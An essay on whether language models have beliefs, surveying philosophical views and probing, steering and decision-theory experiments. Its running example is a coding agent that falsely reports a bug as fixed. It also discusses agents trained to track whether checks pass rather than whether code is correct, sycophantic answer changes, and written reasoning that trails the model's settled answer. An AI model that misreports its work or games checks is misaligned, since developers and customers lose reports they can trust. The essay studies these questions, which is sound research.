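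Because experience is part of the pattern, a system without any consciousness could at best be a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about which AI systems are conscious. He therefore defines "belief*", pronounced with or without the asterisk, which keeps the dispositions to behave and reason but drops any commitment to consciousness. A language model has a belief* that something is so if it:

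- consistently says so when asked;
- often says so when it is relevant to another question;
- rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter; and
- keeps these dispositions until it meets evidence to the contrary.

In 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that models did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then cobalt a few lines later. He found models' answers much more stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models may do better on the periodic table, but the conditions apply to each statement separately, so a model could have beliefs* about chemistry and none about its own work.

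To have a belief* that the bug is fixed, the coding agent would have to do more than say so in a report. It should be willing to remove a temporary safeguard against double charges, and it should not change its answer merely because the developer asks, "Are you sure?" Some of the claims that Yang and colleagues saw agents retract may fail this condition, though a user's objection can be evidence.

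### Arguing directly from what models do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has beliefs. They start from the observation that it understands the question "What is the capital of France?" and answers it correctly, because they think it is a mistake to start from a theory of belief. They then reason that anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things also believes them. Similar steps lead them to conclude that ChatGPT has intentions and goals. They do not insist that these links hold by definition, but they hold that an answer is strong evidence of knowledge and that a sceptic would need strong evidence against it.

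Arguing that language models know things because they answer questions invites the obvious objection that the premise assumes the conclusion. Producing text that we can use as an answer does not imply knowledge, and a sceptic will deny that models answer in the sense that people do. Cappelen and Dever reply that we accept that a stranger has answered a question without examining the stranger's neurons. They also argue that "ChatGPT answered" is not loose talk. Someone who says "three o'clock" at 3:02 can give the exact time if pressed, but Cappelen and Dever find no more precise description that we would use in place of "ChatGPT answered". These replies somewhat weaken the sceptic's position, but we already know that strangers are built like us, and we have no such background evidence about language models.

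The argument moves from knowledge to belief by the epistemic logic principle Kp → Bp (an agent that knows p also believes p), so it works best where the model is reliably right. It does not show that the coding agent believed its false statement that the bug was fixed, because a false statement cannot be known. For such cases Cappelen and Dever offer a rough account called "Saying-to-Believing". On this account, ChatGPT believes something because its training inclines it to say it. This easily explains false beliefs but makes lying and acting hard to describe, since a model playing a villain is inclined to say whatever the villain would say and would therefore count as believing it.

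### Postponing the question with "quasi-belief"

Researchers often want to discuss what a model takes to be true without first settling what belief is. Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* describes a fictional speaker who gives up the word "beliefs" when the audience objects, then gives up one substitute after another, and has no time left to explain the results.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers the term "quasi-belief" for this purpose. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so calling a state a quasi-belief leaves open whether it is a real belief. Belief* is more specific, since it comes with a list of dispositions and sets aside only the question of consciousness.

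Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He finds that ELIZA and a modern language model seem to differ in kind, and that using "quasi" for both hides the difference. A defender could say that ELIZA's few tricks support very few such interpretations, while a coding agent's behaviour supports thousands and lets us predict what it will do next. But Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has real beliefs, and using a neutral term does not settle the question. For example, if knowledge requires belief, we cannot say whether the agent knew that the test was flaky until we know whether it has beliefs.

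### The objection that models only predict text

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. On Shanahan's account, a model asked who first walked on the Moon works out which words are likely to follow that question in the sort of text it learned from, and answers "Neil Armstrong". A bare language model only continues the text and cannot check a belief against the world and find out that it is wrong, as a person can.

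Shanahan directs this argument mainly at the model by itself. He accepts that "believes" becomes more appropriate as engineers connect models to tools, cameras or robots. The coding agent is already a harder case for the sceptic because it can run a test and read the result.

Millière and Buckner give the usual reply, that what a network can do cannot be inferred from how it learned alone. They call it a "redescription fallacy" to conclude that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. Cappelen and Dever compare this inference to concluding that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player.

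Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that tests the reply. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it could do new sums as well. The researchers found that, although its goal had stayed the same, the network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them there instead of relying on memorised examples.

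This shows that a language model's method can't be inferred from its training goal, but it doesn't show that any particular answer rests on more than patterns of words. The training goal also still matters on teleosemantic theories, the source of the selection condition above. Millière and Buckner report doubts that text prediction alone could give a state the function of tracking anything outside the text. They also report an argument that later training can, because it favours states that help the model give factually accurate answers.

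Teleosemantic theories have an awkward consequence for coding agents. If developers reward code whenever it passes an automatic check, training may favour internal states that track whether the check will pass. On these theories, the state behind "the bug is fixed" might then represent only that the code will pass the check. That state would be correct if the code passed, even if the bug was still charging customers twice.

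### The objection that models have no contact with the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, because the things that words refer to are not in the text. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to imitate one of the people. When one of them invents a catapult and writes about it, the octopus cannot connect the word with anything or work out how the device behaves, because it has never seen anything on land. If a language model is in the same position, it cannot have beliefs about catapults, or about customers and payments.

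Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes the network, so there is a causal chain from cats to the network's activations, although it is longer than the one that runs through our eyes. An intelligent enough octopus might also form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about whether the octopus can represent the catapult, because we aren't told what is happening inside it.

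The objection is weaker for an agent with tools. The word "passed" is in the coding agent's context because a test did pass, so the causal link between the word and the event is short. This will not satisfy someone who thinks no amount of text can give words their meaning, because the test result still reaches the agent as text.

Whether a model's words have meaning is a separate question from whether the model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who speaks no French but reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. We can ask whether the sentences mean anything when this person says them, but the person certainly has beliefs. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a model's sentences lack meaning because models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, but accepts that people can gain knowledge from those sentences. Its conclusion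 about meaning would not rule out beliefs, though a reason to deny that models have intentions might also be a reason to deny that they have beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that models resemble libraries, whose contents get their meaning from human authors, but also raise a problem for it. A model can invent a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters. No earlier author used the name for that thing, so the name cannot have inherited its reference. One explanation is that the model intended to name it, which would mean that models have at least one of the attitudes that sceptics deny them.

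### The objection that models are playing a part

In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. In their example, the game of twenty questions, a person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model may say that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If we make it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Its claim to have thought of an object is then part of the character it is playing. The example does not apply to every system, because a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies could choose an object and record it.

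Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI assistant behaves. Philosophers disagree about what this implies for the model's mental states. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views: realism, on which the model has the character's mental states; simulationism, on which it simulates the character; and fictionalism, on which the character is a fiction that the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism, arguing partly that realism cannot explain how training would produce the mental states.

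However, a coding agent can edit real files, unlike a detective in a novel. If information about a missing file leads the agent to search for it, and finding the file ends the search, then something in the system plays much of the role of a belief, whether we ascribe it to the character, the model or the conversation.

We need to distinguish a model's outputs, assertions and beliefs. When a user tells a model to play a flat-earther and it writes, "The Earth is flat," that sentence is an output. To assert something is to present it as true, so that others can hold the speaker to it. The model is playing a role at the user's request, so it has not asserted that the Earth is flat, just as an actor who plays Macbeth does not confess to murder. If it wrote the same sentence to a child who wanted help with homework, we would have much more reason to call it an assertion.

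Some philosophers would still hesitate to attribute beliefs to language models. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons that involve what they want and believe. If an assertion needs reasons like these, a system without beliefs cannot assert anything. We also cannot infer a belief directly from an assertion, because people sometimes assert things they believe to be false.

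To find out what the model believes about the Earth, we need to look beyond what it says in the game. Suppose the user pauses the game to ask for the shortest flight path from Santiago to Sydney for a real trip. On a globe, the path curves far south, towards Antarctica. On the usual flat-earth map, a straight line between the cities crosses the North Pacific. If the model gives the southern route and then resumes its role, that is evidence that it believed all along that the Earth is round. If it gives the northern route and books a real flight on that basis, its role now determines what it does outside the game. If its route changes whenever the question is reworded, it may have no belief about the Earth's shape.

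Saying that a model "was only playing a part" can mean that it had a different belief behind the part, or that it had no belief at all. Dung and Thormann (2026) found that researchers use the vocabulary of role play in many different and possibly contradictory ways. They sort role-play explanations of model deception into types, as a first step towards testing them.

### The objection that models cannot be under norms

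We can criticise a belief, unlike a headache, as mistaken if it is false, and a person who ignores strong evidence against it is being unreasonable. *Are language models rational?* (2024) accordingly treats beliefs as subject to rational evaluation. Schnurr (2017) examines the stronger theory that belief is essentially normative, meaning that nothing counts as a belief unless a certain norm applies to it.

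Hernandez Flowerman argues that if belief has such a norm, even a purely conceptual one, then the way language models are built prevents them from having beliefs. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is faulty but not unreasonable. A sceptic can say the same of the coding agent's report, and criticise the company that built the agent instead.

An argument by the philosopher Grace Helton makes the objection more precise. She argues that someone has a belief only if they ought to change it when they meet strong evidence against it. Nobody ought to do what they are unable to do, so believers must be able to change their beliefs. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, which suggests that it cannot do this and therefore has no beliefs.

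Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can change its answers when it reads new information in its context. This would allow for beliefs that exist as activations during a conversation, but it might not allow for beliefs stored in the fixed weights. In that case, the coding agent could believe that the test had just passed, but its stored information that Paris is the capital of France would not be a belief. That would be strange, since a model's answers are most stable on facts like this one.

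In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) rejects the objection's assumption that belief has special norms of its own. He agrees that people sometimes ought to believe one thing rather than another, but argues that this is because of general considerations such as moral or personal value. For instance, the coding agent should not say the bug is fixed without good evidence, because customers could lose money. If he is right, we cannot deny that models have beliefs on the grounds that they fall outside such norms.

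### Which disputes experiments could settle

Experiments can test whether a model's dispositions stay stable when the wording or the stakes change. Goldstein and Levinstein call for such studies to learn whether a model's plans in games persist when the prompt changes. The results would matter to interpretationists and to anyone who uses the term belief*. They could also show whether the flat-earther still relies on a round Earth when it is not playing that part.

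Researchers can also look inside the network for a state that carries the right information and affects what the model does. Representationalists would want this evidence, and some have proposed four criteria for when such a state is enough like a belief. Cappelen and Dever would be less interested, because they deny that studying a model's internal mechanisms can reveal its mental states. If the coding agent's answers, choices and activations all indicated that it took the bug to be gone, most of these philosophers could agree to ascribe at least a quasi-belief to it.

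Experiments can settle only part of the dispute about contact with the world. Researchers can use them to show that a network trained on text has states whose structure matches that of colours or directions, but not that a causal chain through other people's writing is the right kind of connection for a belief about colours.

No experiment on language models can settle whether belief requires consciousness, whether it is subject to a special norm, or whether Block's machine would have beliefs, because these are disputes about what belief is. Two philosophers could predict everything the coding agent will do, agree about every activation inside it, and still disagree about whether it believes that the bug is fixed.

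## Looking for beliefs inside the network

If a belief is an inner representation, as Fodor and Dretske held, we should be able to look for the coding agent's beliefs among its activations. When a model's weights are public, researchers can record every activation and change any of them to see the effect, which nobody can do with a human brain. The recording is a long list of unlabeled numbers, which researchers usually interpret with a probe.

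### How to build a truth probe

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, and label them. Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
2. Give each statement to the language model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations for the first word cannot reflect the rest of the sentence.
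3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. The probe never receives the text.
4. Test the probe on a new subject. If it learned from statements about cities and inventions but also sorts statements about animals correctly, it has picked up something more general than a list of facts.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this formula:

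p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations for one statement (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and μ is the average of these lists over the training statements. Training the probe sets w, a list of the same length. The dot means that we multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the products. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the statement is true. For example, if there were only two activations, h − μ = (2, −1) and w = (1, 0.5) would give a total of 1.5, and p would be about 0.82.

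We can picture each statement as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and w as an arrow in that space. The probe's output depends only on how far along the arrow the point lies, so researchers call w a "truth direction".

This pattern comes from the language model's training, not from the probe itself. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using statements about animals. Their probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly with the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B, but did little better than guessing when they replaced those weights with random numbers.

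### Probes that need no labels

A probe that learns from labels can learn only from statements whose truth people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a fact about logic, that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They turned each yes–no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They then subtracted each group's average activations, so that the probe could not simply learn to tell "Yes" from "No". Finally, they trained the probe to make the sum of two quantities as small as possible:

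- Consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- Confidence loss = [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The confidence loss prevents this, because two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, all older than ChatGPT, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, even after correcting for bias towards one answer. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but not the probe's accuracy. The result suggested that a model could hold the right answer internally while giving a wrong one.

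However, neither loss measures truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a statement, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth either.

### Why a probe can succeed without finding a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30b. At the three layers they tried, probes trained on labels were right about 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts. They then negated some of the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. They trained new probes on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but the new probes reached only 53% to 60% on the negated facts.

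The method without labels had an accuracy of 50% to 57%, about the same as chance. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each group were true. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies both of Burns and colleagues' conditions because the outputs for a statement and its negation add up to about 1 and neither is close to 0.5.

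Adding negated sentences to the training data would fix this fault, but other properties also coincide with truth on any practical set of statements. A probe might detect whether a statement is commonly believed, or whether it is both true and easy to verify online. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, then labels a cow on sand as a camel. For the coding agent, "the code is right" and "the code passes its tests" would have the same label in most training examples. A probe could learn the second property and appear to detect the first until a flaky test gave the wrong result.

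Even a probe that tracks truth may not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who makes excellent stock market forecasts by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle does not believe these forecasts, and he buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can combine information in the activations into a judgement that the language model never makes.

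A probe's probability also doesn't have to match the model's credence. If a model were 60% confident in a statement, Burns and colleagues' training would still push the probe's output towards 0 or 1, because that lowers the confidence loss.

Results on negation have improved with newer models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes scored above chance on none of the subjects with Llama-2-7B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe that was almost perfect on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified nearly all the negated ones. The same kind of probe worked on both in the middle layers.

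The probes remained weaker when the model had to work something out. Poulis and colleagues tested sums with up to three operations and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. They concluded that truth directions are reliable mainly for facts that a model can recall. Whether a bug is fixed is rarely something a model can recall. Most of these experiments also used models far less capable than those behind current coding agents, because outside researchers cannot record the activations of a model whose weights are private.

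### Four criteria for a belief-like state

A good score is not enough to establish that an internal state is a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a different degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat the state as a belief.

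Accuracy means that what we read from the state should mostly be true on questions we expect the model to know the answer to, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Similarly, to understand a speaker of an unknown language, we would start by assuming that they were right about whether it was raining, not about monetary policy. The state that Azaria and Mitchell's probes found is accurate on affirmative sentences but fails on coherence, because negation reverses many of the results.

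Coherence requires that a statement and its negation get opposite values, and that two ways of saying the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", get the same value. The method should also work for combinations, such as two statements joined by "and". A state could be perfectly coherent and still be inaccurate, for example if it tracks what is true in a novel in which Paris is the capital of Italy.

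Uniformity means the same way of reading the state works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit this criterion is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked truth about cities in one way and truth about numbers in another would still have beliefs in some sense, but we could not use what we learned from easy questions to read its beliefs about questions whose answers we don't know.

Use means that the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. If we shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. The test is harder to apply than this example suggests, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both rely on their beliefs but produce different text.

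A state can be uniform across domains without the model using it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct across several domains, including definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. They found general directions that separated true statements from false ones in every domain, and specific directions that did so in one domain but did little better than chance elsewhere. Pushing the activations along a specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. So the general direction passes the test of uniformity but seems to fail the test of use, and the specific directions do the opposite.

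Ying and colleagues also tested sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They asked science questions, then repeated them with a note in which the user claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths could barely distinguish cases where the model gave in from cases where it kept its answer. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. A developer who worries that a coding agent says "fixed" to please them would therefore need a probe whose training data included sycophantic lies.

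### Applying the criteria to attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to, and on individual attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, since pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behavior, but coherence was only moderate. Like Ying and colleagues, Mendozza and Søgaard found directions that were consistent across subjects when they trained the probes on varied data, with particularly good results for single attention heads. They conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a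 belief because of what it does.

This is the most direct evidence so far that language models meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. But the coherence was only moderate, which matters for the coding agent because it has to combine beliefs about many parts of a program. The split that Ying and colleagues found between general and specific directions is another reason for caution, because a model might have one state that meets the uniformity criterion and another that meets the use criterion, but none that meets both.

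### Reading an answer before the reasoning reaches it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this text is a record of the model reaching its answer, using multiple-choice questions and two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

Researchers tried three ways to predict each model's final answer from part of its reasoning. They applied a probe to the model's activations. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. Finally, they had another language model read the text so far and judge whether the first model had settled on an answer. Ordinary linear probes did no better than chance here because no single token reliably carries the answer, so the researchers used an attention probe, which combines the activations from all the tokens so far and learns which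 ones matter most.

On the easier questions, which mostly required recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. When a question asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe assigned a probability of over 90% to one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", though it need not involve any intention to mislead. They point out that training mainly rewards a correct final answer, so the model has little incentive to state its answer early.

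On difficult science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text reader gained accuracy, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on easy questions and 0.012 on hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its written reasoning lagged somewhat behind its internal state.

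Expressions of doubt were more informative. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation about half as often per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout. In a question about printing part of a list in Python, the model first favoured the answer for Python 2. It then noted that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's output changed at about the same point. But across all the questions, neither the text nor the probe's output consistently changed first.

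These probes learned to predict the model's own final answer rather than the truth, so they avoid the problem of properties that merely coincide with truth. They show when a model has settled on an answer, which is not quite the same as believing it, since someone who has to choose one of four options may settle on a guess. If the coding agent writes a page of careful deliberation about whether the bug is fixed, that does not show that the agent was still undecided when it wrote it.

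### Whether probes can do without behaviour

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, by Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede, argues that these methods are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers also study behaviour in many different situations. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance can guide action, apply across subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet much the same criteria as belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation. Belief responds to evidence and should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on those stakes.

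The coding agent might accept that the bug is fixed because the task requires it to finish, and we could not tell from a probe that reads "fixed" whether it also believed this. Friedman and Duede compare a narrow focus on internal parts to trying to understand flight by studying a single feather. They agree that work on a model's internals can produce important results, but doubt that it will provide most of the explanation.

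Probe results appear to depend on the situation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This happened with information relevant to the conversation, while representations of general knowledge mostly stayed the same. The activations alone do not show whether the model changed its beliefs or began to play a role, or whether the probe stopped working.

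The best reply comes from steering experiments, in which researchers push the activations along a direction and observe what the model does, so the evidence already includes behaviour. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), pushing Qwen2-7B's activations along a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers had an effect of 9.1 percentage points across 617 new questions. Pushes of the same size in a random direction had no significant effect, so disturbing the network alone does not explain the result. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats both steering and text in the context as ways of changing a model's credence. Its Bayesian model accurately predicts behaviour from the length of the context and the strength of the push.

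Steering results can depend on the situation too. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that steering along the direction for a model's own position on a request affects its replies only when the request's framing leads the model to draw on that position. Deleting the direction left the replies unchanged, perhaps because the network stores the same information in more than one place. So a model may still use information even if deleting one representation of it has no effect.

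Steering therefore answers the objection that probes find only patterns the network doesn't use, but it does not separate belief from acceptance, since both affect what an agent does. To separate them, researchers could find a state that influences whether the coding agent stops work, then tell the agent that a mistake would cost the shop a lot of money, without giving it any new evidence about the code. A belief should stay the same, even if the agent now runs more tests before it reports, so a state that changes with the stakes alone is more like acceptance.

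## Testing for beliefs through answers and choices

Outside researchers can ask a model questions and watch what it chooses, even when its weights are private and they can't train probes on its activations or steer them. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, treats choices as evidence of belief, because how likely we think something is affects what we will risk on it. The coding agent that writes "the bug is fixed" may also have to decide whether to put the fix into the live shop, and if it has serious doubts, it should hesitate.

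### One choice fits many beliefs

Suppose the agent can release the fix or hold it back for more tests. Releasing a fix that doesn't work has a cost A, since the shop tells its customers that the problem is over and then has to apologise. Holding back a fix that works has a cost B, since customers go on paying twice in the meantime. If the agent's credence that the fix works is p, releasing it costs (1 − p) × A on average, and holding it back costs p × B. Releasing is better when p is above

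p* = A / (A + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 0.5, and an agent with a credence of 0.67 should release the fix. If a bad release is nine times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 0.9, and the same agent should wait.

Someone who only sees the agent release the fix cannot tell a credence of 0.67 from one of 0.95, because they don't know how much weight the agent gives each mistake. Economists get around this problem with human participants by paying them according to their choices and assuming that everyone would rather have more money. Any such assumption about a language model is hard to justify.

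Asking the model what it wants does not solve the problem. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how they would weigh a missed diagnosis against a false alarm and against declining to decide, then compared these stated preferences with the models' decisions in medical cases. GPT-5's decisions matched its stated preferences in 58% of cases with high reasoning effort and 24% with minimal effort. Preferences inferred from the decisions matched better, at 75% and 82% respectively, as expected because the researchers had fitted them to those decisions. The calculation also assumed that the model's reported probabilities were its beliefs, so it cannot show that they are.

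### Testing a reported probability without knowing the goal

An earlier paper from the same group, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, presents a test that makes no assumption about the model's preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a probability in one context and for a decision about the same case in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. They then compare both answers with what was true. The reported probabilities have to meet two conditions, sufficiency and monotonicity.

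Sufficiency means that the reported probability contains everything the model's choices reveal about the outcome. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The reports match the actual rate, but they may still not be sufficient. Suppose the model diagnoses the disease in 50 of these patients, and 20 of those 50 have it, compared with 10 of the other 50. Its choices separate patients with a 40% risk from patients with a 20% risk, so they contain information that its reports leave out.

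Monotonicity means that the choices shift systematically as the reported probability rises. With two options this is simple, because the model should diagnose the disease more often the more probable it says the disease is. A third option, such as deferring the decision, complicates matters. A cautious model might defer more often as the probability rises from 5% to 40%, and less often after that. Yamin and colleagues therefore consider all the options together. Let dₐ be how much better action a is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy, and let qₐ(p) be the share of cases in which the model takes action a when it reports p. Then the sum over all actions,

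m(p) = Σ qₐ(p) × dₐ

must never fall as p rises. Nobody knows the values of dₐ for a language model, so the researchers search for any values that would satisfy the condition. If there are none, no set of goals can make sense of the choices.

Both conditions follow from a loose definition of rationality. A near-rational agent, in this sense, chooses the probabilities q of taking each action so as to maximise

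Σ qₐ × Uₐ(p) − C(q)

Here Uₐ(p) is the average value of action a for an agent with credence p. The penalty C stands for whatever keeps the agent from always taking the best action, such as random error or habit. The value of an action may depend on whether the patient is ill, but not directly on the evidence. Without that restriction, any behaviour would count as rational, because the agent might value doing whatever it did.

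Every agent of this kind meets both conditions. The evidence enters the formula only through p, so two patients with the same p face the same choice probabilities. Which action the agent then takes is a matter of chance and reveals nothing more about who is ill, which gives sufficiency. For monotonicity, take a credence p with choice probabilities q, and a higher credence p′ with choice probabilities q′. At p, the agent does at least as well with q as with q′, and at p′ it does at least as well with q′ as with q. Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

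(p′ − p) × (m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0

so m cannot fall.

The converse also holds if we allow a slightly wider range of penalties. When m never falls, we can construct a penalty that makes the observed choices optimal at every reported probability. When the choices also contain no further information about the outcome, picking them at random in the observed proportions reproduces the whole pattern of reports, choices and outcomes. A model therefore looks from outside like a near-rational agent whose credences are the ones it reports if and only if sufficiency and monotonicity both hold. A stricter test of the same data would have to assume something about the model's goals.

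### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to four diagnostic tasks. The tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes used patient records, while those on fever and on crying in infants used probability models that a pediatric specialist had built. They ran GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on all four tasks, for a total of 16 model-task pairs. For each case, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

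Sufficiency failed in all 16 pairs. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers trained a separate program to predict who was ill from the reported probability, then gave it the language model's choice as well. On average, adding the choice reduced the program's squared error by about 15% for Llama-4 Scout, but by only about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high effort. The reduction was sometimes larger, as on heart disease, where it was 10% for GPT-5 with high effort and 22% for DeepSeek-R1.

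The results for monotonicity were better. The researchers sorted the reported probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and compared the choices in neighbouring groups. Nine of the 16 pairs showed strict monotonicity, meaning that whenever the choices changed from one group to the next, they clearly changed in the right direction. Six more were consistent with the weaker requirement that m never falls. The remaining pair, Llama-4 Scout on fever, clearly violated it.

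A model can fail the sufficiency test without hiding anything. If each report is a slightly noisy reading of the model's credence, the choice will contain some information that the report lost. The test also does not check whether a model's credences obey the laws of probability, so a model could pass and still be vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose.

### One hidden credence behind sixteen answers

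*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, deals with the noise by treating every answer as an imperfect sign of one latent belief, written z. For each case, they gave a model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and the model had to answer with a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. There were 500 cases in each of three domains:

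- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in the party game Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies; and
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average result.

Two equations connect z to the answers. When the model has to state a probability, the number is a random draw from a bell-like curve, a Beta distribution, with its average at z:

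stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The larger φ is, the closer the stated numbers stay to z. For each yes-or-no decision j,

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and βⱼ is positive

The model answers yes half the time when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, and this value of z is its threshold for that decision. A larger βⱼ makes the threshold sharper. With a threshold of 1/3 and a latent belief of 0.5, the model answers yes 67% of the time if βⱼ is 1 and 97% if βⱼ is 5.

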